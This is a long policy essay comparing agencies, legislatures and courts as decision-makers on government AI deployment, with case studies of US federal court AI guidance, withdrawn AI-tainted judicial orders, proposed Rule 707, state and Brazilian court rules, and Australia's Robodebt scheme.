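Neil Komesar, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, turned such comparisons into a method. In *Imperfect Alternatives*, he argued that choosing the right social goal is not enough, because someone must also choose whether to pursue it through the market, the political process or the courts, all of which are flawed. Luigs (1995), in a review of the book, reports Komesar's complaint that well-known scholars examine one institution closely and ignore the others. Shaffer (2017), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, applies Komesar's method to judges deciding how far to defer to an agency, who must weigh the defects of their own process against those of other institutions.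 Economists call the opposite habit, comparing a real institution with an ideal one, the "Nirvana Fallacy", which Frischmann and McKenna (2019), in *Comparative Analysis of Innovation Failures and Institutions in Context*, trace to Harold Demsetz.

Listing the failings of an agency's AI board proves little until someone compares the board with the legislature that would actually vote, which has a crowded timetable and is subject to party discipline. Defenders of the board must likewise judge it as it actually works, since it may have met only twice and seen only the supplier's figures.

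### The case for internal bodies

The argument for leaving deployment decisions to the institution runs like this.

1. Officials know the task better than legislators do.
2. They can test a system on a small scale and withdraw it quickly if it fails.
3. AI changes faster than legislators can amend statutes.
4. Legislators lack the time and the expertise to judge AI systems.
5. An internal body should therefore make the deployment decision.

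Officials usually know the task. Someone who has read thousands of medical letters knows which phrases hide a serious disability. But knowing how the work was done before doesn't mean the agency understands the software. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the American law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that automation can destroy the justification for giving agencies power. On the usual account, Congress delegates authority to agencies because the world is complicated and agencies bring expertise and flexibility. Courts defer to agencies for much the same reasons. An agency gives up both its expertise and its flexibility when it adopts a system that nobody there understands and that leaves no room for discretion or for giving reasons.

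Calo and Citron open with Arkansas, where in 2016 the human services department replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people at home with a software company's algorithm. It reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The agency and its partners had missed errors that the claimants' side found, and in many instances lacked the expertise to find them. Calo and Citron accept technology in government but want agencies to choose tools that add to their expertise. An agency that builds and tests its own model might well learn something about its decisions.

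Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, answer critics of automation by arguing that an algorithm doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the people who would otherwise decide. Officials tire, forget, and favour information that fits what they already believe. Awards of disability benefit in the US differ markedly from one official to another. Groups often do no better, since a bias that their members share tends to grow when they confer. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that algorithms could cut the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42% with no rise in crime, and could help environmental inspectors find up to 600% more violators.

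Both figures are estimates of what would happen, based on predictions that someone can later check. A benefits agency would find it harder to show that its software performs better than its staff, because people disagree about who is severely disabled.

Still, Coglianese and Lai have the right test, which is Komesar's. Critics of the Arkansas algorithm should compare it with the nurses, who presumably disagreed with one another too. But somebody has to make that comparison, and the department wasn't able to. Legislators couldn't have made it either, though they could have required it before anyone lost care.

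Two other points in the same paper weaken the case for internal bodies. Coglianese and Lai list reluctance to abandon a project after spending heavily on it among human errors, and a committee that has spent two years buying a system is as prone to this as anyone. They also say that automation requires a precise statement of how to trade one value against another, for which an agency needs "sufficient statutory direction and social input". Even an agency that instructs a language model in ordinary words has to choose how many wrongful refusals to accept in return for quicker decisions, and by Coglianese and Lai's account it should not make that choice alone.

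Internal approval can be reversed quickly, which is an advantage while a trial is small. A pilot of use C on 500 claims is easy to stop. After two years, the experienced staff have left and stopping would create a backlog. Finland's Parliament faced roughly this situation with tax returns. A statute can also provide a quick exit, by permitting only a trial or by expiring on a fixed date.

AI changes faster than statutes, so an Act that named a model would be out of date before it came into force. But the question of whether a machine may refuse a disability claim stays the same when a new model is released. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act has lasted since 1998 because it names no particular computer. Rapid change is also a problem for committees, because a board that approved one version of a model has not considered the next.

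The remaining concerns are legislators' lack of time, which Lord Sales also expected, and their lack of expertise. Nobody seriously denies either, so a legislature should not try to choose between models or approve each use. Finland's legislators did neither. The argument for internal bodies supports letting them choose the system and set technical terms of use, but it gives little reason to let them also decide whether a machine should do the task at all.

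### Who decides inside the agency

Officials well below an agency's head often make the agency's decisions. *Subdelegating Powers* (Nou 2017) asks why the heads of American agencies give away powers that Congress gave to them. They do so partly because they lack time and partly to motivate their subordinates. A subordinate who knows more than the head about a problem still has little reason to spend months on the facts if the head may disregard the result. The head can make that work worthwhile by handing over the final decision in a way that is hard to reverse, but the subordinate will then sometimes decide differently than the head would have.

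The US Commerce Department wanted to correct the 2000 census count by statistical sampling, which people expected to help the Democrats. In June 2000 the Secretary of Commerce proposed to give the director of the Census Bureau the final decision on whether to use sampling, because a review by the Secretary would make the decision look as if it rested on something other than statistics. The Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on the census objected that this went beyond delegating the decision to a subordinate, because the Secretary would also give up the power to reverse it.

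An AI board could make the same argument as the Secretary. Its members may test a system more thoroughly if they know that a minister who wants a quick announcement can't overrule them. The chairman's reply also applies, since the board's independence makes the minister less answerable to the legislature, and the legality of the arrangement may depend on that answerability.

Later evidence makes the chairman's worry look more serious. In *Submerged Independent Agencies*, Feinstein and Nou examined more than forty years of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Political appointees who delegated their statutory powers gave most of them to civil servants, whom a new administration cannot dismiss at will, and rarely took them back. Executive agencies made such delegations more often in the last three months of an outgoing administration. Appointees may have been leaving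 power with people who shared their views.

The Federal Communications Commission shows how delegated authority can remain in place after the majority no longer has a reason to answer to anyone about it. In 2011 the commission voted three to two, on party lines, to let one of its bureaus settle disputes about mobile data roaming. Three years later the bureau's head, a career official, decided such a dispute in favour of T-Mobile's reading of the rule. The Republican commissioners disagreed and called for a full commission vote, which never took place.

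None of this evidence concerns AI, and the timing of the late grants suggests a motive without proving one. Feinstein and Nou leave open whether the practice does more good than harm, because it also spreads expertise and keeps agencies working. But the method would suit anyone who wanted a faction's preferences to survive an election. An outgoing leadership could leave a sympathetic official in charge of use B, with the power to decide what counts as suspicious. Its successors might take years to notice, especially since a model's settings need not appear in an official journal. Feinstein and Nou suggest remedies that would apply easily to AI. Delegated powers should expire unless renewed, superiors should have a process for reviewing how subordinates use them, and each new administration should review the delegations it inherits.

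### The case for legislatures

The opposing argument has the same shape.

1. A deployment decision settles conflicts between values.
2. The people it affects have had no say in it.
3. An internal body is judging its own convenience, because its institution keeps the savings.
4. Only a public vote makes anyone answerable for the choice.
5. The legislature should therefore make the deployment decision.

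Some deployments clearly settle conflicts between values. Use C, for example, trades speed against the chance to be heard by a person. Others hardly do. Coglianese and Lai mention a chatbot that resets office passwords with no human involved, and nobody would object to that. A legislature that voted on every deployment would either spend most of its time on trivial ones or approve them all without scrutiny. Legislators also avoid conflicts by writing words such as "reasonable" into an Act, which leaves the agency to settle them.

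The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a more principled answer to the complaint that affected people had no say. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He objects that the demand answers no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of administration.

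In the case of the benefits agency, the reply is that claimants have already had their say, because they helped elect the legislature that passed the benefits Act, and the Act gave the minister the power to decide claims. On this view, asking them again about each new tool would repeat that vote, and would be hardest on people with little time or money to attend meetings.

This argument works for use A. For use C, it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the power in the Act extends to letting a machine refuse claims. If the power doesn't extend that far, the Act gives the system no democratic authority, and a new vote would not duplicate an earlier one. Himmelreich also objects to broad public participation, not to legislation, and his argument relies on existing structures that include statutes. He can consistently oppose a citizens' panel on use C and still want Parliament to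 have authorized that use.

Other philosophers have since taken both sides. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) shares the aim of democratic legitimacy but raises concerns about the burden on participants, and proposes indirect oversight. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues set out to rebut eight common sceptical arguments. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it too early.

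Evidence supports the suspicion that agencies automate for their own convenience. Calo and Citron describe American agencies turning to software mainly to contain costs, and Arkansas hoped to save money. But the two also note that the agencies were short of resources, and legislators set budgets. Legislators can act for their own convenience too. Nou describes one theory that Congress delegates power to agencies so that someone else takes the blame. A legislature with that motive might pass the broadest possible permission for AI and then disclaim responsibility for the results.

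A legislative vote records who supported a measure, but few voters will remove a member over one clause of a long benefits bill, while a minister has to answer questions about the department all year. However, a minister cannot answer for something nobody mentioned. A former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned new colleagues that they might read in a newspaper about a "Commission action" and have no idea what it was, because staff had taken it under one of more than 376 rules delegating the commission's authority. A public vote is useful less because voters can punish members at the next election than because it happens beforehand and in the open. Other bodies can also make decisions in advance and in public.

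### Rules made in public and in advance

In *Democratic Policing* (2015), Barry Friedman and Maria Ponomarenko, then both at New York University, observe that American police agencies have the most power to watch people and use force, yet are the least regulated. Most rely on old, general grants of authority to enforce the criminal law, which legislators passed before police had drones. Police departments have internal rules but seldom publish them. Judges see the results afterwards, usually when a defendant tries to exclude evidence, and mostly ask only whether the police violated the constitution, so nobody asks whether the practice works or is worthwhile.

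*Democratic Accountability and Policing*, a companion piece by Ponomarenko and Friedman, distinguishes "back-end" accountability, which begins after something has gone wrong, from accountability at the "front end", where the public helps to make the rules. Friedman and Ponomarenko want front-end accountability for every police practice that the old general grants of authority cannot plausibly be read to cover. Instead of relying on a statute, a police department could propose a rule, invite comments and answer them, as American agencies do when they make rules that bind the public. In small places, a less formal process might be enough, provided that the public can take part. Secrecy would be acceptable only where operations require it.

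They offer three explanations for why this does not happen already. First, the ordinary duty to consult applies when an agency changes people's rights, but courts treat police tactics as methods of enforcing existing law. The same distinction weakens the major questions argument against government AI. Second, corruption under the old city political machines persuaded reformers to keep politicians away from the police. Third, legislators fear being blamed if they restrict the police and crime then rises. This third explanation matters for the claim that legislators are too busy to deal with AI, because silence out of fear does not show that they think the police decide better.

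The proposal has practical weaknesses. The US has well over ten thousand police agencies, and the vast majority have 25 officers or fewer. An agency of that size can't draft rules on facial recognition from scratch. Consultation also guarantees the public less than the city council votes on surveillance equipment that some local ordinances now require. Writing in the Gotham Gazette about public feedback to the New York police, Friedman and Ponomarenko explain that an agency has to hear the public and respond, but may then do what the public dislikes if it has a factual basis for doing so.

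They would have courts start the process. Without ruling on whether a tactic is constitutional, a judge could refuse to defer to a police practice that lacks democratic approval, or halt it until it is approved, and could treat a practice more favorably if it went through a public process. This fits Fuller's view of what courts do well, because the judge decides only whether a procedure took place. What the rule should be is a polycentric question, meaning its parts depend on one another, and the judge leaves it to people who can adjust those parts together.

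The approach transfers well to benefits. Before starting use C, the agency could publish the types of claim it covers, the error rates in testing and how to reach a human, and then answer objections from claimants and doctors. Disabled people would probably have more influence over those terms this way than through a general election. But the agency would still be making the rule, and consultation can't give it a power it lacks under the benefits Act.

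### What an AI should not decide

Administrative law has more experience than any other field in controlling bodies that know more than their controllers and may not share their aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on that experience to consider how much of the work of governing AI people may hand to AI systems. These systems already help with research and drafting, and may eventually design rules and institutions.

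Caputo takes from the American doctrines the idea that delegation should have a specific and limited purpose, and that some subjects may be best kept out of it. He names two candidates, the thresholds at which an AI risk counts as critical and the military's use of autonomous AI, because of their significance for human life. Even on these subjects, he accepts that an AI could design the mechanism under significant human instruction and oversight. For the less serious question of when a company must test a model comprehensively, an AI could do the research and propose the threshold, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. He would delegate more when a company is allocating its safety testers, because a model may be better than people at spotting neglected risks, and would require explanations and a human signature only for large shifts.

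Reviewing the process could also help. A court that can't judge whether an agency reached the right answer can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones it invented later. Caputo would ask the same of an AI. He thinks that studying how models work and monitoring the reasoning they write out might one day reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Those methods are still imperfect, and he presents his lessons as preliminary.

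Use D, in which a language model rewrites guidance, endangers fewer lives than an autonomous weapon, but it affects every claimant, and his reasoning suggests a similar division of labour. The model could draft three versions and estimate how many people each would exclude, and someone whom the legislature can question would choose between them. The same division applies to approving a system. If a committee asks a model whether the agency should adopt use C and copies the answer into the minutes, the agency has a record of approval, but no official has judged whether to adopt the system.

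## How courts have adopted AI for their own use

Courts decide whether other public bodies had authority to automate, but they also use AI themselves, mostly on terms that judges and court administrators set without a legislative vote. In the US federal courts, a task force of judges and court staff wrote the guidance on AI use. The public learned its contents only after two judges had withdrawn orders containing errors that AI had helped produce.

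### Who runs the federal courts

The Judicial Conference of the United States, a body of federal judges led by the Chief Justice, sets national policy for the federal courts, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts carries it out. But each of the 94 federal districts manages much of its own business. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the system has "basically 94 independent IT departments".

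Congress has authorized part of this arrangement. A statute established the Judicial Conference of the United States, and section 612 of title 28 of the U.S. Code provides money for the courts' information technology. In September 2025 the Conference approved the plan that governs how the courts spend that money (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2025). The courts therefore have clear authority to buy software, but, as with an agency, that authority doesn't settle how a judge may use it.

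Some known uses are modest. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the federal appeals court for the western states uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers brought 49% of that court's appeals last year. Three appeals courts also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Jeffrey Sutton, chief judge of one of them, said that the software doesn't reject appeals and that the clerk's office asks the person to correct and refile the document. This is a mild form of decision support, but a misread word could matter a lot to someone who has no lawyer to notice it.

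### The interim guidance of July 2025

Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office, set up the advisory task force on AI in 2025. It sent interim guidance to all federal judges and court staff on 31 July. That October, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee:

- Judges and staff may use AI tools and experiment with them.
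- They should not delegate "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, and should take extreme care with new legal questions.
- They should check everything the tools produce, and both the users and those who approved the use are accountable for the work.
- They should consider whether to disclose that they used AI, and to whom.
- Each court should consider defining the tasks for which its people may use locally approved tools.

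The letter presents all this as suggestions and "temporary guideposts", and describes no penalty for ignoring them. The warning about core functions resembles the rule against subdelegation, but it does not resolve the difficult cases. For example, a law clerk who asks a chatbot to draft an order has not let it decide the case, but the draft may determine which arguments the judge considers.

FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that a spokesperson declined to provide a copy of the guidance. The judiciary had still not published it in September 2026, according to InternetUA. Unpublished guidance is a recurring failure of internal approval. A litigant who suspects that a chatbot wrote part of an order can't check whether the judge followed the courts' own advice. There may be good security reasons to withhold some of the text, but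 they can hardly cover all of it, since Conrad summarized most of its subjects for the Senate without apparent harm.

### Two withdrawn orders

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. He withdrew his opinion on 23 July, after the company's lawyers pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law. He replaced the order after the state's lawyers asked for clarification.

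Neither judge publicly blamed AI at the time. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to both on 6 October to ask what had happened. Neals answered that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a chambers policy he had until then given only orally. Wingate answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) notes that both judges issued drafts that had not gone through their chambers' usual review.

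Both orders came before the interim guidance, so they don't show that it failed. In each case, the courts caught the mistakes because a well-resourced opponent read the order closely and complained. If the losing side had been a prisoner without a lawyer, the order might have stood. The second failure mode here is that courts correct errors only after making them. The public explanation came even later, after a senator requested it.

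Lawyers who make the same mistake face harsher treatment. Conrad's letter lists the rules under which judges may punish lawyers and litigants for filings that fall below the required standard. A judge's errors can lead to an appeal or to a conduct complaint, which other judges consider.

### How many judges use AI

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a random-sample survey that Jaitley, Linna and colleagues conducted in December 2025. They wrote to 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in the groups they studied, and 112 replied.

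| Question | Share of judges answering |
|---|---|
| Have used at least one listed AI tool in judicial work | more than 60% |
| Use one every day or every week | 22.4% |
| Use AI for legal research, the most common purpose | 30.0% |
| Formally prohibit AI in chambers | 20.4% |
| Discourage it without prohibiting it | 17.6% |
| Have no official policy | 24.1% |
| Say court administrators have offered no AI training | 45.5% |

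Fewer than one in four of the judges approached took part in the survey, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. Only six appeals judges replied. The survey is therefore a better guide to the variety of practice than to exact rates of use. Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* quotes the survey's conclusion that there is "no dominant model yet emerging across chambers".

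Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports on interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states, early users of AI who kept mostly to lower-risk work. Several compared the tool to an intern and asked it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. The sample is small, and one of the two organisations behind the study was the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells legal AI to courts.

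The survey went out four months after the guidance, which was meant for every federal judge. Yet a quarter of respondents had no official policy, and Rodriguez told Law360, "There are no standards right now." The guidance had apparently not yet given judges much of a shared practice. Uneven rules are a third failure mode, because two people with the same kind of claim may face different risks of an AI error depending on which judge gets the case. The argument for varied rules is that courts can learn from each other's experiments, which is hard when they don't record or publish what they tried. In late 2025, an information-sharing site was still only an idea under evaluation.

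### What the Conference did in 2026

The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) reported in March that several of its committees were considering a question Conrad had raised about whether the judiciary should switch on generative AI in the legal research products it buys for all judges. The Budget Committee discussed the long-term cost, and the committee on court administration planned to decide after hearing from the others. Legal research was already the most common use of AI among the judges in the survey.

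Misuse of AI was among the "hottest topics" at the September meeting, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the 24-member task force, said it had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, one of which became the interim guidance. According to InternetUA, he expected further proposals within a year, which would then go on the Conference's agenda. The interim guidance would by then have been in use for about two years.

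### The public route for rules of evidence

Federal courts follow a more open procedure when they change the rules that bind the parties. Under the Rules Enabling Act, an advisory committee drafts a rule and publishes it for comment. The draft then goes to a standing committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. The Court must send an approved rule to Congress by 1 May, and the rule takes effect on 1 December at the earliest unless Congress passes a law to stop it. Such a rule may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right", and a rule on evidentiary privileges needs an Act of Congress.

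Even an ordinary change to the evidence rules takes a long time. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) had an amendment about witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements ready for the later stages of the procedure, and expected it to take effect in December 2026.

AI evidence entered this procedure because of a gap in the existing rules. Expert witnesses must show that their methods, including any AI they use, are reliable. But a party might offer an AI system's output through a witness who only ran the system. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, testimony that no rule of evidence squarely prevents.

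Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published it in August 2025 and held hearings in January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts counts more than 70 written comments. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought any rule premature, while many, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

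The committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version covers only products of artificial intelligence and takes its definition of that term from an Act of Congress. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would have to give its opponent fair notice.

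On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to put the new draft forward. It would need a second round of public comment, and members wanted technical experts to examine it first. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* explains that they planned an October symposium on whether the rule and a companion draft on deepfakes were necessary. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive its comment period, which is true of the published text, but the redraft remains a working document. No federal rule specifically on AI evidence is in force.

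The courts did not apply this procedure to judges' own use of AI. That broke no law, because the Act concerns procedure and evidence in cases, and the draft guidance is advice to staff. But under the redrafted Rule 707, a party who relied on an AI system would have to prove its reliability and warn the other side, while under the guidance a judge who relies on a similar system need only consider whether to mention it.

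Some of this difference is justified. A jury can't cross-examine software, but judges must usually give reasons, and anyone can look up the cases they cite. This check works well for legal research but less well when a judge relies on an AI summary of a long record, because the published opinion may not show what the summary left out.

The history of Rule 707 also supports both sides of the argument about speed. The public process had produced no rule after three years of study, but it let people outside the courts find a serious fault in the definition before it could do any damage. They had no such chance with the interim guidance.

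### Two earlier disputes over court technology

Federal judges have twice ruled against the judiciary's own use of technology. In both cases, Congress had already given them a rule to apply.

*Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2010) arose from a trial in San Francisco about California's ban on same-sex marriage. The judge planned to stream the trial to courthouses in other cities, but the district court had a local rule against broadcasting trials. In December 2009, shortly before the trial, the court announced an amendment to allow a pilot project. It invited comments over the New Year holiday, but before the comment period ended, it declared the amendment already in force because of an "immediate need".

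The Supreme Court stopped the broadcast by five votes to four. A federal statute requires a court to give "appropriate public notice and an opportunity for comment" before it changes a local rule, and the majority found neither adequate notice nor an urgent need for the change. It reasoned, essentially, that courts must follow regular procedures if they require others to do so. It expressed no view on whether courts should broadcast trials. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, noted that the trial court had received 138,574 comments, all but 32 in favour.

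The statute applies broadly to rules for the conduct of a court's business, so a district might have to consult the public before adopting a binding rule on AI. It probably would not have to do so before circulating advice. This gives courts a reason to issue advice instead of rules, much as laws on full automation give agencies a reason to add an official's signature.

The second dispute concerned PACER, the online service through which the public reads federal court records, usually for ten cents a page. Congress had allowed the Judicial Conference to charge for access "only to the extent necessary". Three non-profit organisations sued for refunds, claiming the courts had spent the money on other things. In *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States* (2020), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the fees could pay for the electronic filing and docket system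 behind the service, but not for unrelated projects such as online services for jurors. The government later agreed to settle for $125 million.

The judiciary had treated a narrow power to charge for one service as a way to fund its technology in general. Its committees had not prevented this, and a court corrected it only years later. Self-review, in which an institution judges its own conduct, is the fourth failure mode, and courts are unusually exposed to it because judges also decide the final appeal. But the two cases show that judges can rule against their own institution when a statute sets a standard and someone has the right to sue. A litigant who objects to a judge's use of AI can appeal the result, but has no comparable statute for challenging the policy that allowed it.

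### California, New York and Brazil

Other court systems have adopted published rules without waiting for their legislatures to pass a law on AI.

California's Judicial Council adopted rule 10.430 after public comment, and it took effect in September 2025. The rule requires any court that doesn't ban generative AI to adopt a written policy on it. The policy must forbid staff from entering confidential information into public systems and require them to check output for errors and bias. The state constitution empowers the council to make rules for the courts, provided they are consistent with statute. One member from each house of the legislature sits on the council, so legislators had a small part in adopting the rule.

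Rule 10.430 is binding, but it covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. A separate advisory standard covers their work on cases. California Courts (2025) had set out this division in its plans that spring. Its model policy called for disclosure when AI had produced a substantial portion of something given to the public. The final rule requires disclosure only when AI produced all of it, so a clerk who changes one sentence of an AI draft may not have to disclose anything.

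The 58 trial courts have taken different approaches beyond the published minimum. San Francisco and three other counties require training, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), while Los Angeles offers it without putting it in its rules. This variation is easier to defend than the federal variation because every court starts from the same minimum.

New York chose more central control. Its interim policy of October 2025 limits judges and staff to approved products and requires training. Joseph Zayas, the state's chief administrative judge, had appointed the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) to study the subject, and its first annual report includes recommendations on ethical use by judges. His office announced the report, which the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues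 Inaugural Annual Report* (2026) calls "a landmark document". That praise, which may be deserved, came from the institution that had appointed the committee.

Brazil has the most detailed rules of the three. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of nearly all the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution sorts AI systems by risk, forbids some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will commit a crime, and requires an impact assessment for high-risk systems. Judges may use generative AI as support but remain responsible for the decision. A national committee that includes people from outside the judiciary can revise the risk classifications.

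| Court system | Who made the rules | Do they bind judges deciding cases? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Advisory task force | No | No |
| California | Judicial Council | No, an advisory standard applies | Yes |
| New York | Court administration | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | National Council of Justice | Yes | Yes |

Brazil's National Council of Justice gets its power from a 2004 constitutional amendment. Most of its members are judges, and the rest are prosecutors, lawyers and two citizens chosen by the houses of Congress. Brazil's Congress helped create the council but did not approve Resolution 615, the council's rules on AI in the courts. The US Congress also created the Judicial Conference, but all of the conference's members are judges.

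### Judicial independence as a reason to keep legislatures out

Courts have one reason agencies lack for making decisions about AI internally. An agency exists to carry out the legislature's instructions, but a judge must sometimes rule against the legislature, and a law about how judges work could be used to influence their decisions. In *United States v. Klein*, just after the Civil War, the Supreme Court refused to follow a statute that required courts to treat a presidential pardon as proof of disloyalty. A statute specifying which research tools judges should trust might raise a similar concern, especially if legislators disliked one tool's results.

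Judges also need to deliberate in private. Congress doesn't vote on which books a law clerk reads, and few people think it should.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would create a task force aimed at closer oversight of AI in US courts, including its effect on the accuracy of court records, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts*. CongressDocket's summary states that the director of the National Institute of Justice would choose the task force's two chairs, and that its report would go to the Attorney General as well as to Congress. The institute is part of the Justice Department, which appears in federal court more than any other litigant. An outside review would reduce the courts' role in reviewing themselves, but this one would give a frequent litigant a leading role in examining how the courts work.

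The bill (U.S. Congress) does guard against another conflict of interest by barring outside members who work for or take money from AI companies. By contrast, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) included an employee of Spellbook, which sells AI software to lawyers, among the 18 people it appointed to a standing committee on AI in November 2026. It also appointed Nichole Patton, a Cook County judge who had complained to Law360 that her court had never been given the chance to discuss AI. Including vendors may give a committee more knowledge of the products but make it slower to recommend against buying them.

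The federal courts have been more secretive about AI, and have improvised more, than judicial independence justifies. Publishing the interim guidance would not influence the outcome of any case, and neither would setting common minimum rules on training and confidential data. Judges could do both themselves, as California's did. Courts cannot avoid correcting some errors after the fact, because appeals work that way, but they could still record and announce when AI contributed to an order they withdraw.

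Congress already regulates court technology without dictating how cases are decided. Section 753 of title 28 requires a verbatim record of court sessions, by shorthand, sound recording "or any other method", under regulations that the Judicial Conference makes. Much like a framework statute, it sets out what litigants are entitled to and leaves the choice of equipment to judges. A similar law could require courts to publish and consult on their AI policies, and it would be hard to call that interference.

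The argument from independence is weakest where a court would let a system decide. Federal judges relied on an Act of Congress to get help from magistrate judges, who lack life tenure. In *Gomez v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court read that Act narrowly and held that magistrates could not select the jury in a felony trial without the defendant's consent. If delegating part of a trial to another human judge required a statute, delegating a ruling to software should require at least as much. Independence is also meant to give litigants a judge who takes instructions from nobody, and a court that issued a vendor's draft rulings unread would give up some of that independence even if no legislator had interfered.

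## How agencies have adopted AI for benefits, debts and health care

Agencies can't claim independence from the legislature as courts can, and their automated decisions reach far more people. The best-documented failure is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients on an unlawful basis between 2015 and 2019. Robodebt used simple automation rather than AI, but it is relevant because government lawyers and policy staff warned before it began that the law would have to change, and the government went ahead without changing it.

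### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their income every two weeks, and the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, adjusted the benefit. The tax office's income figure was usually an employer's total for a year or for a period of employment. If that figure didn't match what the recipient had reported, staff had traditionally investigated and might ask the employer for records.

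Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. This calculation is correct only for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight.

For example, a simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in all. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight.

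| While she was claiming | True figures | Averaged figures |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | None | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but unless she can prove it, she receives a demand for A$5,850.

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act already let computers make benefit decisions. Robodebt was still unlawful, because no provision let the department treat an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

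### The advice that the law would have to change

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for the legislation. In late 2014 its lawyers and policy staff advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the Act, which would need amending. A February 2015 briefing to the Social Services Minister, Scott Morrison, also noted the need for legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The government announced the measure in the May budget and counted on the savings.

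Staff ran the first version by hand from mid-2015, and the department moved it online in 2016. Newspapers soon carried many complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, opened an inquiry in early 2017. In a report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's planning and letters but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal position.

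Other warnings had just as little effect. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided in several cases that an average could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher body considered the point, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. A private law firm reached much the same view in 2018, but the department left the firm's advice in draft.

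The Solicitor-General, the government's senior counsel, advised in September 2019 that averages alone were not enough. In November the government stopped relying on them and conceded a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

Robodebt is the clearest example of an agency ignoring legal advice. The agency's lawyers got the answer right in 2014, but the people they advised also wanted the savings, and nobody outside government could see the advice. A bill would have forced a minister to explain to Parliament why a person who had been paid correctly might owe A$5,850. Parliament could still have passed the bill, making the scheme lawful but just as unfair, at least until voters noticed and pushed for a change.

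### Repayment, findings and reform

In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, and the government did not admit liability.

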